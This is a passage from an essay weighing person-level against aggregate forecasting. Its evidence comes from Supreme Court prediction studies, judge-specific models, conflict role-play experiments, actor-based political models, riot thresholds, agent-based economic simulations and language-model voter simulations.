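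Knowing about individuals helps when it reveals the size of the shock. If a government is about to cut housing benefit, a forecaster who knows which voters receive it and how they reacted to earlier cuts can estimate the swing. A model based on past vote shares can't, which is the situation Lucas had in mind. But if the shock is a scandal that nobody has heard of yet, the same information about voters doesn't help the forecaster.

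Some group outcomes, such as the number of deaths in a year, are totals of nearly independent events, so modelling each person adds little to the forecast, even decades ahead. If each of 100,000 people has a 1 percent chance of dying this year, about 1,000 will die, give or take 30 or so. An insurer can forecast that total from a mortality table without knowing anyone's medical history. A model like life2vec is better at predicting which people will die, but it can hardly improve the forecast of the total. Over decades the total becomes less certain, mainly because of epidemics, new treatments and other changes that affect many people at once. The population also ages, but demographers can allow for that by grouping people by age and sex.

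### Nine justices

The argument for modelling persons should be strongest where a few people make the decisions and outsiders can study each of them. The US Supreme Court has nine justices, who publish their votes and reasons, and forecasters have dozens of new cases to predict each year.

Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts for the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. Martin, Quinn and colleagues' *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* is a shorter account by the same team. The model was trained on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used only six facts about each case, such as which court it came from, who was appealing and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Two decision trees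 first predicted whether the decision would be unanimous. If not, nine more trees each predicted one justice's vote. The 83 experts, 38 of them former clerks to a justice, could read whatever they liked. All forecasts preceded oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers.

Later models covered longer periods or used more information. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that retrains before each term and tested it on two centuries of cases. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on briefs, lower-court rulings and oral arguments from 2010 to 2023, and had it predict each justice's vote in the 2024 term. He compares the model with FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the Court's decisions.

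| Forecaster | Term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a tree for each justice | 2002 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Legal experts | 2002 | 67.9% | 59.1% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816 to 2015 | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 2024 | 80% | 76% |

In 2002, the experts and the model predicted votes about equally well, but the model did much better on outcomes. It was better at predicting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who was near the centre of the Court and often decided the result. Feldman (2026), who writes a newsletter on legal statistics, notes that a model can get most votes right and still miss the outcome if it gets the pivotal justices wrong. This may also explain why Stiglitz's model did worse than the FantasySCOTUS players on votes but better on case outcomes.

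Both sides in the 2002 contest predicted each justice separately, so it didn't compare persons with aggregates. A simple aggregate forecast would have been to always pick the side that appeals, which according to Feldman has historically won at least 66 percent of the time. Someone who did this could have expected to get about 45 of the 68 cases right. The model got 51, but a difference of six cases could easily be luck. The experts did worse than always picking the appealing side, and their majority view on each case was right at most 66 percent of the time. Katz and colleagues' model made a similarly modest gain, beating a simple baseline by nearly 5 percent over the past century of cases.

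Stiglitz's result is the most impressive, but the term had fewer than 60 cases, so his model's lead over the FantasySCOTUS players was three or four cases. He ran the test after the term ended. The model he trained, Llama 3.1, was released before the term began, so its original training data can't have included the decisions. But he used other, unnamed models to extract the important points from the documents, and if their training data included the decisions, those points could reflect some hindsight.

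Human accuracy also varies a lot from year to year. Nielson, a fellow of the Civitas Institute, reports that the FantasySCOTUS players together predicted 94.74 percent of cases correctly in the 2025 term, up from 76 percent the year before. This jump is larger than the gap between the two methods in the table for 2002, or between the two for 2024. Josh Blackman, who founded the site, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the Court has become easier to predict because the newer justices leave fewer votes in doubt. So a forecaster's accuracy depends a great deal on which justices are on the Court.

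Language models that predict Supreme Court votes may be modelling two blocs of justices, with little use of knowledge about each individual. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four leading models, all released before the 2025 term began, on every case argued that term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes reflected the usual split between liberals and conservatives, which they predicted too often. In an informal test described in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, a popular AI model predicted that 21 percent of the 2024 term's decisions would be unanimous, but 42 percent were.

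### What a judge's record adds

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, compared person-level and pooled models. He used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, because French law gives judges wide discretion on this. He trained some models on a single judge's rulings and another on many judges' rulings, treating the judges as interchangeable. He scored them by F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and reaches 100 percent for perfect predictions. The single-judge models scored up to 92.85 percent, while the pooled model scored 82.63 percent, although it was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings.

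These figures exaggerate the typical benefit because they compare the best of many single-judge models with one pooled model. Mothers won 67 percent of the rulings overall, and a judge who sided with them nearly every time would be easy to predict. The models also took the facts from the rulings, which judges write after deciding, so the models weren't forecasting in the ordinary sense. Still, Zambrano found that single-judge models did consistently better on their own judge and transferred poorly to others. When only one person decides, knowing that person's record seems to help.

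Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested how well a justice's general outlook predicts his or her decisions. They gave ten language models the facts of 110 decided Supreme Court cases and asked how an unnamed justice had answered the main legal question. For each case they asked about both the author of the majority opinion and the author of the dissent, so a model with no information about the justice would be right exactly half the time. Adding a profile based on the justice's earlier opinions, covering, for example, how much weight he or she gives to a law's literal text, raised average accuracy to 61.7 percent. The best model reached 71.2 percent.

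The gain came entirely from dissenters. Without a profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, perhaps because they had read about these cases in training. With a profile, their accuracy rose from 9 to 41 percent for dissenters but fell from 91 to 83 percent for the majority's authors. This might help a lawyer preparing an argument for a particular justice. But dissenters don't determine the outcome, so predicting them better doesn't by itself improve forecasts of the Court's decisions.

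None of these court studies shows that modelling persons extends the prediction horizon. The forecasts reached at most some months ahead, and Stiglitz's model made its final prediction only when oral argument ended. Further ahead, the main difficulty is that justices leave and are replaced. Katz and colleagues point out that the 2002 model only works for the nine justices it was built on. By the 2012 term, four of those nine had left, including O'Connor. The rule that the appealing side usually wins can still be applied when the justices change.

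Aggregate rules can also go out of date. Over the two centuries that Katz and colleagues studied, the Court upheld the lower court's decision in about 60 percent of cases, whereas today it usually overturns the decision. But that change took generations. Stiglitz adds that a justice may vote differently when a new colleague changes the balance of the Court. Lucas's argument assumes that what we measure about people stays the same when conditions change, but a single justice's voting record may not stay the same.

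### Acting out a conflict

Wars and strikes often depend on a few parties who respond to each other. One way to predict what they'll do is to have other people play their parts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tried this on six real conflicts. Some students took the roles of the parties and acted out the dispute, and their decision served as the forecast. Other students, and 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, read about the conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the comparison to eight conflicts:

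| Method | Forecasts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

A random guess among three or four possible decisions is right 25 to 33 percent of the time, so the game theorists may have done no better than chance. Earlier studies had found a similar advantage for role-playing. According to *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment*, role-players were right in 56 percent of 143 predictions about five real situations, while experts who gave only their opinion were right in 16 percent of 172.

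These percentages are less secure than they look because many of the forecasts concern the same few conflicts. If one conflict happens to suit role-playing, it can produce dozens of correct forecasts. *Assessing Game Theory* (2012) reports that role-playing did better than the other methods in five of the six original conflicts. A method with an even chance of beating the others in each conflict would do so in at least five of six about 11 percent of the time. The later results strengthen the case for role-playing, but forecasts of thirty or forty new conflicts, made before anyone knew the outcomes, would be much more convincing.

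Green's results often support simulating decision makers, but they give little support to modelling particular persons. The students didn't know the real negotiators and had no special expertise. They knew what each side wanted and had to respond to an opponent who pushed back. This exchange seems to be what improved the forecast. Someone thinking alone has to imagine every reply, which becomes difficult after the first few moves.

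An AI system could play both sides of a dispute thousands of times, which no group of students could do, but it might play them badly. Park and colleagues' simulated people were more calculating about money than the real ones. Simulated negotiators with the same fault might not reproduce decisions that people make out of pride or anger. Detailed profiles of the actual leaders might correct this, but Green's experiments can't show whether they would.

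The role-playing evidence also concerns the next decision in a dispute already under way. A forecaster can't brief the players for a strike ten years ahead, because she doesn't know who the parties will be or what they will want. According to the review of the earlier studies, role-playing works best when two parties are responding to a large change. It may therefore help most when past data are a poor guide, as Lucas's argument suggests, but it still requires a known dispute.

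### Bueno de Mesquita's actors

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast political decisions since the 1980s with a model of the actors involved. For each actor, experts estimate the outcome it wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. The simplest way to combine these estimates is a weighted average:

forecast = sum of (influence × interest × position) / sum of (influence × interest)

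Suppose three parties negotiating a budget want to spend 20, 50 and 80 billion, and their influence is 50, 30 and 20. If they all cared equally, the forecast would be 41 billion. But if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first party cares 0.4, the second 1 and the third 0.9, the forecast rises to 49 billion. Bueno de Mesquita's model also simulates rounds of bargaining, in which each actor decides whether to challenge another, offer a compromise or give in.

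Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported that forecasts from Bueno de Mesquita's model were right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita has often cited this figure, which critics have often questioned. Outsiders can't check most of the forecasts, and a success rate means little without a base rate. If the questions all had obvious answers, 90 percent would be a poor result. The model also depends on experts' estimates, which may account for some of its success.

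*The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues, gives better evidence. They collected experts' estimates of what each government wanted on dozens of proposed laws, then compared several models' predictions with the outcomes. The simple weighted average did at least as well as more elaborate bargaining models, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's. Knowing the actors' positions helped, but simulating how they would reason about one another seems to have added little. Green's result was different, perhaps because his conflicts had fewer parties and more room for surprise, while EU governments negotiate under settled rules and habits of compromise.

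Either version of the model needs a list of the people or parties who will take part in the decision. The model can be useful for a decision due next year, but for one due in 15 years, the forecaster would first have to predict the elections, deaths and coups that determine who will take part.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked language models 42 questions about the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026, after the models' training data ended. At each of 11 points in the first week or so, the models were given only the news published up to then. They reasoned more reliably about economic and logistical effects, such as the consequences of a halt in Qatar's energy production, than about leaders' signals and politics among many actors. Some expected escalation before the fighting began, but early on many also expected rapid containment, and they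 shifted towards predicting a longer conflict only as it unfolded. The researchers describe this as a case study, not a scored test of forecasting, but it suggests that these models had the most trouble with the part of the war that depended most on a few persons.

### Crowds, markets and simulated populations

Details about individuals can matter a great deal when people influence one another. In an example the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person starts and nobody follows. The two crowds have almost identical averages, so an aggregate model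 would predict the same outcome for both.

The example supports modelling persons in principle but also shows how accurate the model would have to be. A forecaster who is 99 percent likely to be right about each person's threshold has only a 37 percent chance of being right about all 100. Some of her mistakes wouldn't matter, but one near the start of the chain could ruin the forecast. Real crowds are usually less fragile because many people have similar thresholds and don't all watch the same neighbours. When a crowd is this fragile, the best a forecaster can do is simulate many slightly different crowds and state the odds of a large riot. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at this kind of statistical forecast, at least for fairly simple chaotic systems.

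Economists have built simulations of this type for whole countries. In an **agent-based model**, many artificial households and firms follow stated rules and trade with one another. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, 2023) simulated Austria with millions of such agents, using national accounts, census data and records of which industries supply which. They compared the model's forecasts of growth, inflation and other national figures with those of standard models, which use only a few national series or describe the economy through typical households and firms. They present theirs as the first agent-based model that can compete with standard models in forecasting.

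Matching the standard models is an achievement for a simulation with so many more parts, each of which could go wrong. But parity also means that simulating millions of agents brought no large, clear gain in accuracy over modelling a handful of totals. The agents followed fairly simple rules, and the researchers chose their numbers and types to match official statistics rather than copying real Austrians. A model of actual persons might do better, but the comparison gives no evidence that it would forecast further ahead. Most of what makes the economy hard to forecast, such as a financial crisis abroad or a jump in energy prices, comes from outside the model and affects all the agents.

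Researchers can now use language models to give each simulated person opinions as well as a rule for spending money. In *United in Diversity?* (2024), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues gave three language models background information on about 26,000 Europeans and had them predict how each would vote in that year's European Parliament election. The predictions largely failed. Their accuracy varied between countries and languages, and they required detailed information about people's political attitudes. A survey that collects this information could also ask people which party they support.

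This failure occurs because individual errors cancel only if they are independent, and the 26,000 simulated voters all share the mistakes of the language model they run on. If the model overestimates support for green parties by 3 points, adding a million more voters wouldn't reduce the error. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had the same kind of fault, as they relied too much on stereotypes. Past election results can correct a known bias, but part of the simulation's accuracy then comes from an aggregate model.

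Nobody seems to have shown that simulated voters predict an election a year ahead better than polls and past results do. A simple test would be to publish a simulation's forecasts for many elections a year in advance, alongside forecasts from a regression on polls, and compare their scores afterwards. The Economist and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* was a similar contest between language models and people to predict court rulings, but no scores seem to have been published.

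Simulated populations may be more useful for policies that nobody has tried. Poledna and colleagues used their model to estimate how Austria's Covid-19 lockdown affected each industry, although there was no earlier lockdown to fit an aggregate model to. An AI system that understood how different households respond could improve such estimates even if it couldn't predict the next pandemic. The estimates are hard to check because nobody could observe how Austria's economy would have fared in the same epidemic without a lockdown.
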